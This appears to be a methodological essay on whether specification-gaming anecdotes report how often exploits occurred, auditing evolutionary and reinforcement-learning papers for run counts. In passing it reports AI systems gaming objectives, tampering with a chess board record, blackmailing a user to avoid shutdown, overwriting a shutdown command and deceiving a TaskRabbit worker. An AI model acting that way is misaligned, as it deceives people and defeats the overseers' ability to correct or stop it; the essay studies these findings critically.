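At least 44 percent of these anecdotes contain a frequency word, compared with 6 percent of the list's entries. Length explains part of the gap, since a paragraph has more room for an adverb than a one-line summary. The stories that appear in both collections suggest that retelling also explains some of it. The landing software, GenProg's empty list and the tic-tac-toe player all have a frequency word in the collection but not in the list. These omissions lost little, given what the words referred to, but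 a summariser who drops "sometimes" from a description of a force calculation will probably also drop it from a sentence about runs.

### Do numbers follow replicated experiments?

On a first reading, the collection seems to give the number of runs where the surprise arose in a replicated experiment, but not in the two categories that writers on AI safety quote.

The part about safety holds, since none of the 16 anecdotes about misspecified fitness functions and bugs gives a number of runs, while three of the other 16 do. It is also fair to say that safety writers draw on the first 16. Lehman and colleagues connect the misspecified fitness functions to AI safety in their discussion, and the list borrows the stories of the carbon atoms, the landing software and the organisms that played dumb, among others. But three is a small number. If the three were scattered at random over the 32 anecdotes,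 they would all fall outside the first 16 about one time in nine.

The part about replication fits the anecdotes less well. It fits EQU, and also the step counter, which came from a planned set of 50 populations. It does not fit Tierra, because that number comes from a single run that Ray did not plan to compare with anything.

The omissions are more damaging when the experiment had many runs. Aevol's costly genes came from a heavily replicated experiment, but the anecdote describes the outcome only in words. In another Avida story, reviewers noticed that the evolved populations in a submitted paper fell into two groups, one with genomes of about the original 50 instructions and the other with genomes about twice as long. Organisms with an odd number of instructions could, after a particular mutation, run past the end of their own genome and copy the whole thing again. The replicate populations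 in the dataset were already sorted into two types, but the anecdote omits the number of each.

The exploit categories also show signs of repetition. Krcah's towers appeared in a "first set of experiments", and NERO's robots "consistently" climbed walls, which implies more than one observation. William Punch's search for low-energy arrangements of carbon went through at least two rounds before the physicists he was working with ended the collaboration. After the atoms piled up on one point, the physicists repaired their energy model, and the next search broke a different physical law. This suggests that the model was easy to exploit. But the two exploits were different, so they don't count as two occurrences of either one, and the anecdote doesn't include the number of searches in each round.

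Contributors who replicated their experiments could have reported a number of runs, but often didn't. For a few anecdotes, such a count would not make sense. Kenneth Stanley was breeding pictures on the website Picbreeder when he noticed that the eyes of an alien face had moved down and begun to look like the wheels of a car. This happened to one person at one sitting, and it matters because of the search algorithm it inspired. Carole Knibbe was surprised that genome size in Aevol scaled with mutation rate, in the non-coding part of the genome as well as the coding part. That is a relation across many runs, so it can't be counted as present or absent in any one of them.

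### What "fact-checked" covers

Lehman and colleagues call their paper a "fact-checked collection" in the abstract, and they kept the phrase when the paper appeared in the journal *Artificial Life* in 2020. In the discussion, they describe their aim as collecting and validating "the true stories from the original scientists", so they checked the anecdotes by asking the scientists involved.

Several anecdotes have more than a witness's word as evidence that the event happened. There are videos of Sims's creatures toppling over, of Krcah's pole-shaped somersaulter, and of the six-legged robot walking on its elbows. One of Bentley's evolved tables was built and stayed in use for nearly two decades. Other details rest on the witness's word alone. For example, the source given for the claim that some robots in the light-signaling experiment lit up after finding food, then hid the light by driving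 behind the food, is a personal communication.

The method can miss details, as the step counter shows. In the anecdote, the organism stops "exactly at the trail's end". In the original paper, each organism met one of four trails, two with only right turns and two with only left turns. On the left-turn trails, the organism in the anecdote stepped one cell off the end and stopped, which was the imperfect strategy the researchers had expected. On the right-turn trails, it counted its steps, turned round and went back along the trail, so it never touched an empty cell. When Grabowski and colleagues lengthened a right-turn trail, it turned back before reaching the end. All five of the paper's authors also co-wrote the collection, so the people best placed to catch the simplification missed it. The main point still holds, since the organism did count steps and nobody had expected it to.

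How often something happened is a separate question, and in at least two cases one email would have answered it. The step-counter paper had already reported its total of 50 populations, and the Aevol paper had reported its total too. Dusan Misevic, who co-wrote the Aevol paper, was one of the collection's three organisers.

The number of runs would have been harder to report for older anecdotes. Sims's creatures date from 1994 and the tic-tac-toe competition from a university class in 1997, and the people involved may no longer have known how many runs they did. Even so, a contributor who remembered only that the behavior happened once and that nobody tried again could have reported that.

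## Why the numbers were left out

Towards the end of their paper, Lehman and colleagues give three reasons why stories that every experienced researcher in digital evolution knew had so rarely been published. Surprise is subjective, and many scientists think it has no place in a paper. The surprising behaviour was often irrelevant to the research question, or stopped the researchers from answering it. Finally, papers by convention report the final successful experiments as if there had been no others, and reviewers often punish anyone who departs from this convention.

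These reasons account for missing papers. A missing count is a different omission, because somebody has told the story and left out a number.

The organisers asked for surprises, and a collection of surprises probably favours first occurrences. A researcher who sees the same trick in five runs is surprised only by the first, and so has one story to submit. Subjectivity explains very little of the missing run counts, because whether a creature walked or fell over is a matter of fact.

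A more important reason is that the exploit was irrelevant to the research. A researcher who wants creatures to walk needs to know why they are falling over, and one case is usually enough to find out. Charles Ofria, whose digital organisms evolved to play dumb on his test, kept revising his method and finally solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each line of descent. The anecdote describes each step but doesn't report how many populations behaved this way, which he didn't need to know.

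The convention of reporting only final experiments is the most harmful, because it can mislead readers who look up the number of runs. Suppose a laboratory does 10 runs with a bug in its simulator, sees the exploit in 4 of them, fixes the bug, and then does 30 more runs for publication. The paper will correctly report 30 runs, and the true figure of 4 in 10 will not be published. Anyone who combines the anecdote with the paper will take 30 as the denominator, although the exploit could not have appeared in any of those runs.

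This convention can't fully explain the omissions. The papers on the step-counting organism and Aevol's costly genes reported the total number of populations, but that number is missing from the anecdotes. Some numbers were dropped in the retelling, while others were never recorded.

### Exploratory runs and old memories

Many of the exploits turned up in exploratory runs, while researchers were still building or debugging a system. Lehman and colleagues say so for several anecdotes. Karl Sims's creatures fell over when he first tried to evolve walking, so he gave each one time to settle before scoring it. The developers of NERO stopped their robots from climbing walls before they released the game. Nick Cheney and colleagues found that their soft robots were sinking into the simulated floor and drawing energy from the force that pushed them out. The researchers increased the damping, raised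 the minimum body size and changed how the simulator chose its time steps.

These repairs probably explain the missing counts, though this is an inference. Once someone fixes the bug, later runs can't exploit it. Someone who planned 50 runs and fixed the bug after the second will never know how the other 48 would have ended without the fix.

The inference that nobody logged the exploratory runs is weaker. The closest thing to a statement of this is a remark in the abstract that "one-off surprises are collapsed into a single data point". Some of the researchers may have had old result files but not checked them because nobody asked for a count.

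Forgetting is also an inferred explanation. Several contributors were recalling events from 20 or more years earlier, but the recent anecdotes lack counts too, so forgetting probably wasn't the main cause. The Q\*bert exploit was new when the collection appeared. So was an experiment by Kai Ellefsen, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune, in which simulated agents were supposed to learn which objects were edible. The agents evolved to ignore the objects and reverse their last result, because food and poison always alternated. Clune was one of the collection's organisers, so he was well placed to supply a number.

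### What the retelling removed

Before 2018 most of these stories spread by word of mouth, and Lehman and colleagues mention their use as "comic relief during talks". This may help explain the missing numbers, though they don't make that connection themselves. A speaker telling a funny story about a creature that somersaults instead of walking might leave out that it happened in, say, three runs out of 40, because the audience would start to wonder about the other 37.

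Krakovna has stated that she spent about ten hours in all on the specification-gaming list, shortened some of the summaries, and kept only clear hacks. How this affected run counts is again an inference, but ten hours left no time to search the original papers for them. Her criterion also didn't depend on frequency, since an exploit that occurs in one run out of 1,000 is just as clear a hack as one that occurs in every run.

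The spreadsheet has no column for the number of runs, so the submission form probably didn't ask for it. Krakovna could have added the question with almost no effort. However, many contributors were passing on somebody else's result and could not have answered without reading the original paper, and some might have given up on the form.

### What a list can prove without rates

Krakovna could reasonably reply that she didn't need run counts. Her argument that closing loopholes one at a time doesn't scale depends on having many different examples, which the list provides.

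The designers of the Lego-stacking robot rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face, and it flipped the block over. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a better specification would also require the top face to be above the bottom face, and the bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block. Each condition is obvious once mentioned, but any real task depends on many such assumptions, and most of the false ones are details that never occurred to the designer. If 50 designers overlooked 50 different things, the fifty-first will probably overlook something else. This conclusion holds whether the robot flipped the block in every training run or in one out of 20.

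Exploits can be common even when each loophole is rarely used. Suppose a system has 50 loopholes and each turns up independently in 2 percent of runs. A designer who checked any one of them would think it too rare to worry about. But the chance that a run avoids all 50 is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36 percent, so nearly two runs in three would contain at least one exploit.

Rates can also go out of date as learning algorithms improve. Krakovna and colleagues argue that a very good algorithm may find an intricate way round a slightly wrong specification where a poorer one would not. If an exploit turned up once in 1,000 runs in 2017, a stronger algorithm might find it in every run. The loophole would still be there, so the anecdote would remain useful after the rate was out of date.

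This is a strong defence, and the purpose Krakovna describes does not require any run counts. Its weak point is that the loopholes on her list come from dozens of different systems, while the arithmetic above put all 50 in one. Showing that patching fails requires cases in which somebody closed a loophole and the same system found another. The digital-evolution collection has a few, including Ofria's organisms, Peter Krcah's jumping creatures and William Punch's carbon atoms. Yet patching one loophole at a time, though tedious, succeeded in the end for Ofria and for users of GenProg, the program-repair system. Lehman and colleagues report that changing the fitness function or forbidding certain behaviours eventually worked in every case with GenProg. It is unknown whether patching would have worked for Punch, because the physicists ended the collaboration after the second exploit. Extrapolating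 that patching would fail in larger systems is reasonable, but the anecdotes don't test it.

### From many loopholes to a common problem

The list becomes a problem when people use it to show how often AI systems game their objectives. Krakovna and colleagues end their post by saying it demonstrates "the magnitude of the problem and the sheer number of ways" in which an agent can game a specification. It does demonstrate the number of ways, but it demonstrates the magnitude only if that means variety, and many readers will take it to mean frequency.

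Later authors can then cite the post for the frequency claim, as Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues do when they state that reinforcement-learning agents commonly hack flawed evaluation functions. The post links to a spreadsheet in which no entry has a run count, at least in the saved copy. The statement may well be true, but nobody in this chain of citations has measured how often agents do this.

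Little in their own paper depends on that sentence, because they went on to measure rates. They compared four pairs of openly available language models, in which the second model was the first after further reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. In every pair the second model gamed its tasks more often, by 32 to 170 percent in relative terms. One anecdote from each model would have shown only that both can cheat. They also noticed that the earlier models sometimes made too little progress on the harder tasks to have any chance of cheating, so part of the increase may reflect greater ability rather than a greater inclination to cheat.

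### The criticism of anecdotes about scheming

The fullest published criticism of anecdotal evidence in AI safety is *Lessons from a Chimp*, by Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) at the UK government's AI Security Institute. The paper examines research on a related subject, whether AI systems scheme, which means covertly and strategically pursuing goals that their developers did not intend. It compares this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes.

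Ape language researchers collected impressive moments. A chimpanzee named Washoe saw a swan for the first time and signed "water bird", and people repeated the story as evidence that she could combine words. Nobody had worked out how often such combinations would arise by chance. Then Herb Terrace, a psychologist who had hoped to prove that his own chimpanzee could use language, documented every interaction between the animal and its trainers. He found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the right signs. Funding for the field collapsed after he published.

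Summerfield and colleagues accept that examples illustrate what a model can do and help readers judge the possible harm. They recommend that each example come with a figure for how often the behaviour occurred and a clear description of the circumstances. They complain that people select striking examples and that the caveats then get lost. For instance, OpenAI's published account of tests on GPT-4 described how the model tried to hire a worker through the website TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots, and pretended to be blind. Later accounts often omitted that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and had operated the website on the model's behalf.

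Even when a paper reports rates, a frequency word can hide them. Summerfield and colleagues discuss a study in which language models played chess against a strong program and sometimes tampered with the record of the board. According to the study, models like o3 and DeepSeek R1 "often" hacked the game, but o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74 percent of games and DeepSeek R1 in 8 percent. If "often" can cover both rates, readers can learn very little from the same word in the digital-evolution anecdotes.

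Critics of anecdotal evidence also answer the objection that anecdotes are good enough for anyone worried about the worst case. A tennis player who calls a ball out when it was in may be cheating or may have made one mistake, and only repetition can distinguish the two. This argument applies less well to specification gaming. Training reinforced the boat's circling in the lagoon because it earned points, so the circling was not a random slip. The definition of specification gaming also doesn't require intent, so there is no hidden motive to establish. But we don't know whether a second training run would have produced the same behavior, and on this point the criticism applies in full.

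Summerfield and colleagues rely on the same anecdotes themselves, although they insist elsewhere that a tendency has to be measured. They write that systems trained by reinforcement learning are "prone to misalignment" when the reward is underspecified, which is a claim about a tendency. They refer to a large literature on specification gaming and related problems, and for specification gaming they cite the post by Krakovna and colleagues. They cite other work for the related problems, so the claim doesn't rest on the post alone.

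### Replies from researchers who stage demonstrations

The replies mostly defended particular studies. *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, quotes Aengus Lynch, the lead author of an Anthropic study in which models threatened to blackmail a user who planned to shut them down. Lynch said he had set out to build a demonstration "as shockingly harmful as possible" to educate people about the risks. When a model found a harmless way out, such as emailing the chief executive, the researchers closed it off by adding that the chief executive was on a plane. His colleague Evan Hubinger said they had been open about this being a stress test and not normal use. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit, felt that the criticism grouped his work with weaker studies, and *Lessons from a Chimp* had praised the controls in his experiment.

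Nobody claims in these replies that a demonstration measures how often the behaviour occurs in ordinary use. Lynch argues that a shocking example teaches people what could happen, which is close to Krakovna's reason for using her list in outreach. Nobody was trying to produce most of the examples on her list, so they can't be dismissed, as his can, as the product of a scenario in which researchers had removed every other option. But Lynch could run his scenario 100 times and count the results, whereas Sims had no reason to keep evolving creatures that fell over.

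Other researchers wanted more than demonstrations. José Orallo, who works on AI evaluation at Cambridge, told Transformer that the right question for safety is how likely a behaviour is, what conditions make it more likely, and by what mechanism. Some people who produce demonstrations agree. Palisade Research, which had publicised a test in which models sometimes overwrote a command to shut down, concedes in *Help keep AI under human control* that current research on model behaviour "mostly produces existence proofs". These reveal less than Palisade would like about when and why models act as they do.

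Harry Mayne, a doctoral researcher at Oxford who has worked with researchers from the institute behind *Lessons from a Chimp*, divides safety work into three steps in *AI Safety Researchers Should Care About Eval Quality*. Researchers first list the threats, and one proof that a behaviour is possible is enough to include it. They then judge each threat's severity by combining its likely harm with how often it would occur in realistic use. Finally, they divide money and people between the threats. By this account, the anecdotes in the two collections complete the first step for specification gaming but contribute almost nothing to the second.

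Mayne also considers the argument that exaggeration does no harm if frightening demonstrations attract money to the field. He suspects that they do attract more money than they misdirect, but he lists drawbacks that the argument omits. Funders may stop trusting researchers who overstate risks, the money tends to stay with whichever threat attracted it, and progress becomes hard to measure. The last matters most for specification gaming, because a researcher who claims that a method reduces it has to show that some rate fell, and a collection of anecdotes doesn't provide a starting rate.

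### A survey that would ask the practitioners

Lehman and colleagues proposed surveying digital evolution researchers about how often they experience surprise, but noted that the answers, like the anecdotes, would depend on self-reports. They suggested checking those reports against physiological signals measured while the experimenters worked, though they admitted this would probably be expensive.

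A survey asking researchers how often they were surprised would be a poor guide to how often exploits occur, even if they answered accurately. Lehman and colleagues observe that researchers develop better intuitions about evolution as they gain experience. An experienced researcher might see as many exploits as a beginner but be surprised by far fewer. Asking each respondent how many runs they made in their latest project and how many ended in an exploit would be more informative.

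Dharna and colleagues had an obvious opportunity to carry out the survey for their 2026 sequel, since Lehman and Clune were among its authors, but they produced another collection of anecdotes. In the same year, Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues wrote that there had been little systematic research into when specification gaming arises and what drives it. They were writing about language models, so someone may still have surveyed researchers in digital evolution.

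## Recovering run counts from the evolutionary papers

Without such a survey, an auditor who wants to know how often an exploit occurred has to go back to the paper behind the anecdote. Eleven papers on evolved programs, circuits and creatures are the source of many of the best-known stories in the two collections. Two of them report both the number of runs and the number that produced the surprising result. Another reports 100 runs for each version of its experiment, but the exploit would have gained nothing in any of them. The run counts for the other eight are still unknown, although how the researchers found and repaired the exploit often suggests what to expect.

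### Five steps and four outcomes

An auditor can take an entry from either collection through the same five steps:

1. Find the paper that the entry cites. If both collections tell the story, compare their citations, because they sometimes differ.
2. Check that the paper mentions the exploit at all. It helps to search for the mechanism and the repair, since a nickname like "playing dumb" may come from somebody who retold the story.
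3. Find the number of runs, which is usually in the methods section or a figure caption. Authors also call runs replicates, trials, experiments or populations. They often give a number for each treatment, meaning each version of the conditions they compare.
4. Decide whether the exploit arose in those runs or in earlier ones.
5. If a number is still missing, look for a thesis, archived code and data, or an account by somebody who worked on the experiment.

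The search ends in one of four outcomes:

- **Both numbers.** The paper gives the number of runs in which the exploit could have appeared and the number in which it did.
- **Denominator only.** The paper gives the total for those runs, but not how many showed the exploit.
- **Neither.** The paper gives no usable total. A paper that reports the exploit in three runs but omits the total belongs here too, because three runs alone can't give a frequency.
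- **A count for different runs.** The paper gives a total, but the exploit had no chance of appearing in those runs.

A count for runs other than those behind the anecdote is the most damaging result, worse than an obviously missing count, because an auditor who finds a clearly stated 100 in a methods section has little reason to keep looking.

The hardest step is deciding when the exploit arose, because the paper may never mention it. The anecdote helps if it describes the order of events. The methods section may also contain traces of a fix, such as a rule that gives each creature time to settle before scoring starts or one that excludes bodies below a certain size. A reader who knows the anecdote can match the rule to the exploit and infer that the reported runs came after the fix.

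### Both numbers: EQU and the step counter

According to the digital-evolution collection, EQU, the hardest logic function available to the organisms in Avida, evolved in "about half" of the replicate populations. *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) reports the exact figure, 23 of 50. The populations evolved under identical conditions except for their random seeds.

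In the main experiment, organisms earned extra processing time for performing any of nine logic functions, with the largest reward for EQU. In further experiments, the researchers stopped rewarding some or all of the eight simpler functions and counted again.

| Functions rewarded | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 (46%) |
| EQU and all but one or two of the others | 360 | 124 (34%) |
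| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

The middle row combines 36 sets of conditions, one for each way of leaving out one or two simpler functions, with ten populations in each. Adding up the rows gives 147 of 460, or 32 percent, but that figure depends on how many populations the researchers assigned to each row. Here, changing only the rewards took the rate from nearly half to zero, so any frequency has to come with a description of the set-up.

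Lenski and colleagues also counted the populations that, surprisingly, reached EQU by way of a harmful mutation. In each of the 23 successful populations, they looked at the mutation immediately before the one that produced EQU. Five of these were harmful when they appeared. The researchers reversed each of the five in the first organism that could perform EQU, and in three cases the organism lost the function. So at least 3 of the 23 populations had depended on a harmful mutation. The true number could be higher, because the researchers did not test earlier mutations this way.

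The right denominator for this surprise is the 23 populations that evolved EQU, since the others could not have reached it by a harmful step. Dividing by all 50 would instead estimate how often a new population evolves EQU by a harmful step.

The anecdote also mentions "two cases" in which a mutation cut fitness by half. Lenski and colleagues describe two mutations that reduced fitness by more than half, both in the single population chosen for a detailed case study. If these are the two the anecdote refers to, a reader who took them for two populations would count one run twice. In the anecdote, both cases prepare the way for EQU, but in the paper only one of these mutations was a stepping stone to it. The other damaged the organism's ability to copy itself, and the next mutation cancelled the harm.

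The step-counting organism, which appeared in 1 of 50 populations, is the other case with both a numerator and a denominator. Grabowski and colleagues could give the numerator because they knew that the other populations had evolved different strategies for following the trail.

Their reconstruction of the organism's ancestry shows how much this figure depends on run length. The population evolved for about 11,200 generations, and the organisms first managed the right-turn trails around generation 9,625. If the researchers had stopped every run at generation 9,000, they would have reported that no population evolved the behaviour.

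The figure also depends on the trails, and might well have been zero if their lengths had varied. Both right-turn trails had exactly 127 steps after the third turn, and the organism's counting loop ended after 127 steps. Grabowski and colleagues had not intended this regularity, and they infer that evolution took advantage of it. When they tested the organism on an unfamiliar, longer right-turn trail, it followed the trail but failed to reproduce. The collection lists this case under solutions that exceeded expectations, though it partly resembles the exploits.

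### Food, then poison: a count for different runs

Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune (2015) studied why neural networks that learn something new tend to forget what they knew before, in *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills*. Their simulated agents live through alternating summers and winters. Each season lasts five days and has its own four items, two nutritious and two poisonous. Every day an agent meets each item once and either eats it or ignores it. The researchers reassign the poisonous items at random in each generation, so agents can't inherit the answer and have to learn it during their lives. An agent that still remembers the summer items when summer returns will outperform one that has to learn them again.

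The experiment became famous for an exploit that does not appear in the paper. The networks ignored the items and relied on food and poison always alternating. Applying the five steps to this case shows how easily an auditor could miss the omission.

The paper is easy to find because both collections cite it, but the three researchers never mention in it that the items had once alternated or that any network had taken advantage of this. A keyword search for "pathological" may mislead, because the word appears in two passages that don't concern the order of the items. One is about networks that never learned anything and therefore appeared never to forget anything. The researchers kept these from distorting the comparison by using only the 50 best runs from each treatment. The other is about networks that performed badly because selection put too much weight on having few connections.

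Searching for the entry's wording would not help either. In *Specification Gaming Examples*, the networks are meant to classify mushrooms and fail to learn any features of the "input images". The published experiment has no images, and each item has its own input neuron, which is active when the item is present. The mushrooms probably come from Lehman and colleagues, who used a mushroom as an example of a poisonous item.

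Ellefsen and colleagues report repeating each treatment 100 times with different seeds. The two main treatments selected networks either for performance alone or for performance with a penalty for each connection. They tested both again with the agents' memories wiped at the end of every season, and again without neuromodulation, the mechanism that lets a network switch learning on and off in particular connections. If they repeated all six treatments 100 times, the paper includes at least 600 runs.

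The methods section says, "Each day we randomize the order in which food items are presented." This is the repair that Lehman and colleagues describe, so all of these runs came after it. The exploit would not have helped in them. An agent that ate every other item would eat two of the four each day, on average one nutritious and one poisonous, for an average score of 0.5. That is the same score as for eating everything or nothing, whereas the alternating order had allowed a perfect 1.0.

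An auditor who skipped this check might combine the anecdote with the paper and conclude that the exploit appeared in at least 1 run out of 100, which makes it sound rare. Or the auditor might notice that the paper describes no such networks and conclude that the count was 0 out of 100, which makes the anecdote look doubtful. Both figures use runs in which the loophole was closed, so the exploit could have appeared in one early run in 20 or in every early run.

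Ellefsen and colleagues mention preliminary runs only to explain how they chose the weight of the connection cost and why they rewarded networks for behaving differently from one another. They don't say how many there were. The exploit may have first appeared in these runs, but nothing in the paper confirms it.

The researchers reported frequencies when they needed them to test their hypothesis. They found that 31 percent of the runs with a connection cost produced a separate module for learning, compared with 4 percent of those without. They gave no count for the networks that exploited the alternating order, because those networks had no bearing on the hypothesis once the order was random.

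The last step is possible in this case because the researchers deposited their source code, configuration files and data in Dryad, a public archive. Somebody could restore the alternating order, make 100 new runs and count how many end in the exploit. This would give both numbers for a reconstruction of the flawed experiment, but not the original tally, because the early version may have differed in other ways. For most purposes, a rate measured on a documented set-up would still be more useful than a half-remembered count from an undocumented one.

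### Populations, generations and test lifetimes

Papers on evolution contain several large numbers that an auditor could mistake for the number of runs. The table includes Thompson (1997), *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, which studies a circuit evolved on a reconfigurable chip to tell two tones apart. In the table, "Open" means that the number still has to come from the original paper or its author.

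| Experiment | Runs | Population in each run | Generations in each run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenski and colleagues | 50 in the main experiment | 3,600 | about 15,900 |
| Grabowski and colleagues | 50 | up to 3,600 | about 11,200 |
| Ellefsen and colleagues | 100 per treatment | 400 | 20,000 |
| Thompson | Open | 50 | 5,000 |

In the two Avida experiments, 50 is the number of separate populations, and so the number of runs, but in the tone experiment it is the size of one population. McDaniel's slides on the paper, which have the same title, list "Population size: 50" among the settings. Each new generation consisted of the best candidate circuit from the previous one, unchanged, and 49 offspring. All 50 belonged to the same run, so an auditor who read this as 50 repeats would report a false run count.

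Members of a population can't be counted as separate runs because they share ancestors. In the case study by Lenski and colleagues, the harmful mutation that came just before EQU created a genotype that only two organisms ever had, yet the most abundant type at the end of the run descended from it. An auditor who counted the organisms that could perform EQU at that point would find many, all because of one event in one lineage.

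Generations are successive stages of a single run. Generation 5,000 starts from what generation 4,999 produced, so it is not a new attempt. More generations give a run more time to find an exploit, as the late appearance of the step counter shows. Run length is therefore worth reporting alongside the number of runs, but can't replace it.

The number of genomes tested is no better as a denominator. In the main EQU experiment, each population tested about 12 million different genomes on average. The populations rewarded only for EQU tested more, about 21 million each. Counting each genome as an attempt would give about 600 million attempts in the main experiment and over a billion in the other. The useful comparison is still that EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations in the main experiment and in none of the 50 rewarded only for EQU.

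Test lifetimes cause a similar problem. Ellefsen and colleagues tested the best network from each run in 80 randomly generated lifetimes, so each treatment has 8,000 rollouts but only 100 runs.

### Exploits that the researchers repaired first

The food-then-poison case is probably not unusual. Lehman and colleagues describe several other experiments in which researchers found an exploit, fixed it and then got better results. They don't give the run counts, but given this sequence, a published count would probably describe the runs after the fix.

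Three of the list's entries come from Karl Sims's 1994 work on virtual creatures, which evolved to fall over, twitch or clap. The falling creatures came from his first attempts to evolve walking, where fitness was average speed over ten simulated seconds. The twitching came from the swimming experiments, because a simple method of calculating motion accumulated errors when small body parts moved fast. The clapping came from the jumping experiments and exploited a bug in how the simulator handled collisions. Each exploit arose in a different task and was possible in a different set of runs, so the total number of runs in the project would be the wrong denominator for any of them.

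Sims also fixed these faults before the creatures evolved more realistic ways of moving. If his published total covers the later creatures, it counts different runs from those that showed the faults. The period that lets a creature settle before scoring starts would suggest that the falling exploit was no longer possible.

Nick Cheney and colleagues' 2013 paper on soft robots warrants the same suspicion. Robots that had shrunk to a few cells made the simulator take larger time steps, which meant they could sink into the floor. The repair included raising the minimum body size. If the paper reports a number of runs alongside a minimum body size, an auditor should check whether that minimum is the original or the raised one before using the number.

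The anecdote about Charles Ofria's organisms that played dumb needs three run counts: one for the test with fixed inputs, one for the test with random inputs, and one for the final version, which the organisms could not get round. Both collections cite a 2001 paper by Claus Wilke, Ofria and others on evolution at high mutation rates. Lehman and colleagues connect the anecdote to that research without claiming that the paper describes the exploit. If the paper includes this control, its runs probably used the final version, since only that one did what Ofria needed.

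Peter Krcah's 2008 paper on evolving robots may be an exception. His jumping creatures exploited two scoring rules in succession, and Lehman and colleagues describe the work under each rule as a set of experiments. He noticed the somersaulting creatures because some individuals had improved their jumping scores nearly tenfold, so he already had results to compare. He may have published the flawed runs along with the rest. If so, the paper should give separate run counts for the first rule, which rewarded tall towers, and its replacement, which rewarded somersaults, because each exploit depended on a different rule.

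The number of runs is harder to recover for Robert Feldt's aircraft-landing experiment. In 1997 he tried to evolve software that would brake a landing aircraft smoothly by adjusting the pressure on two drums attached to a cable. He expected this to take many generations, but evolution almost immediately produced nearly perfect solutions. He found no bug in the evolutionary algorithm and began to suspect the simulator, where very large forces overflowed and came out as zero. This speed suggests that the exploit was easy to find, but "almost immediately" refers to the number of generations and could describe one fast run or 50.

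Both collections cite Feldt's 1998 paper, *Generating diverse software versions with genetic programming*. Producing many versions of a program usually takes many runs, so the paper may well give a total. It is unclear whether he made those runs before or after he repaired the force calculation. If the paper doesn't settle this, an auditor could check the 1999 workshop paper and 2002 thesis in which Feldt developed the idea of using evolution to find software faults, both cited by Lehman and colleagues. Because he had turned the exploit into a research topic, he had more reason to describe it carefully than if he had only wanted to get rid of it.

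### When the citation leads to the wrong record

The stories about GenProg, the program-repair system, show why an auditor should compare citations. *Specification Gaming Examples* gives Westley Weimer's 2013 paper, *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms*, as the source for the empty list and the deleted answer files. Lehman and colleagues cite that paper for the empty list and the programs that slept forever, but they cite a 2010 paper by Eric Schulte, Stephanie Forrest and Weimer on repairing programs in assembly code for the deleted files. An auditor who followed only the link in *Specification Gaming Examples* could conclude that no run count exists for the deleted files without opening the paper about that experiment.

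Weimer's conference paper is three pages long, which leaves little room for the methods and results of several experiments. It is also a secondhand source for the empty-list incident, because MIT Lincoln Laboratory ran the evaluation in which it happened. The most likely sources for a run count are therefore the laboratory's records and people who worked there.

Whoever finds those records will have to decide what counts as a run. For GenProg, it would be one attempt to repair one faulty program. Twenty attempts at the sorting program with different seeds would be 20 replicates, but one attempt at each of 20 different programs would not, because the empty-list trick depended on the sorting program's test, which checked only that the output was in sorted order.

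The oscillator entry has a more promising source, Bird and Layzell's *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (2002), which describes an experiment in evolving hardware. The list's entry mentions only one result, a circuit that picked up signals from nearby computers instead of oscillating. According to Salon's *When machines breed* (2004), Bird and Layzell also found it hard to explain many of the designs that stayed within the rules. So the experiment produced several circuits, and some of them apparently oscillated without using those signals.

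That means not all of the final circuits used the exploit, which the entry doesn't convey. The number of runs is unknown, because the circuits could have come from separate runs or been relatives within one population. The paper is still a good place to look for both numbers, because the radio is its subject and researchers writing about an exploit have no reason to leave out the runs that produced it.

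The tone-discriminating circuit also has its own paper. The list's entry concerns a logic gate that was disconnected from the rest of the circuit but necessary for it to work. Thompson calls his paper a "detailed case-study", and a case study can explain thoroughly how one circuit works without showing whether a second run would produce anything like it. The circuit's existence also doesn't establish that he made only one run. An auditor should look for any mention of repeats, and then check whether he examined their circuits for the same peculiarity. If he examined only one circuit, the total number of runs wouldn't be enough to calculate how often the peculiarity appeared.

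### Results for the eleven papers

In the table, "open" again marks a number that still has to come from the original paper, which may report it, or from the people who did the work. Where the history of the exploit suggests a particular outcome, the last column includes it as a forecast.

| Exploit or surprise | Runs reported | Runs that showed it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| EQU by way of a harmful mutation (Lenski and colleagues) | 50, of which 23 evolved EQU | At least 3 | Both numbers |
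| Step counter (Grabowski and colleagues) | 50 | 1 | Both numbers |
| Alternating food and poison (Ellefsen and colleagues) | 100 per treatment, all after the repair | Not reported | A count for different runs |
| Radio in place of an oscillator (Bird and Layzell) | Open | Open | Open; both numbers possible |
| Disconnected but necessary logic gate (Thompson) | Open | Open | Open |
| Falling, twitching and clapping creatures (Sims, 1994) | Open | Open | Open; any count probably for different runs |
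| Towers and somersaults (Krcah, 2008) | Open | Open | Open; separate counts possible for each scoring rule |
| Robots sinking into the floor (Cheney and colleagues, 2013) | Open | Open | Open; any count probably for different runs |
| Braking force that overflowed to zero (Feldt, 1998) | Open | Open | Open; depends on when he repaired the simulator |
| Organisms that played dumb (Wilke and colleagues, 2001) | Open | Open | Open; any count probably for different runs |
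| Empty list from a sorting program (Weimer, 2013) | Open | Open | Open; probably neither |

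## Recovering run counts from reinforcement-learning papers, videos and posts

The main results of a reinforcement-learning paper are usually learning curves, which plot an agent's score during training, and the caption often gives the number of runs behind each curve. But the exploit tends to be reported elsewhere, in an aside about early experiments or in a video. The five steps used for the evolutionary papers therefore often produce a clear total that is unrelated to the exploit.

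### Which number is the number of runs

Researchers who train agents use various words for a run, and some of those words have different meanings in other papers. In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated robot arm to stack Lego bricks. They call each separately trained system an agent, and they trained 10 for each condition. Many of those agents learned from 16 "workers" that gathered experience in parallel but shared one network, so the 16 workers count as one run.

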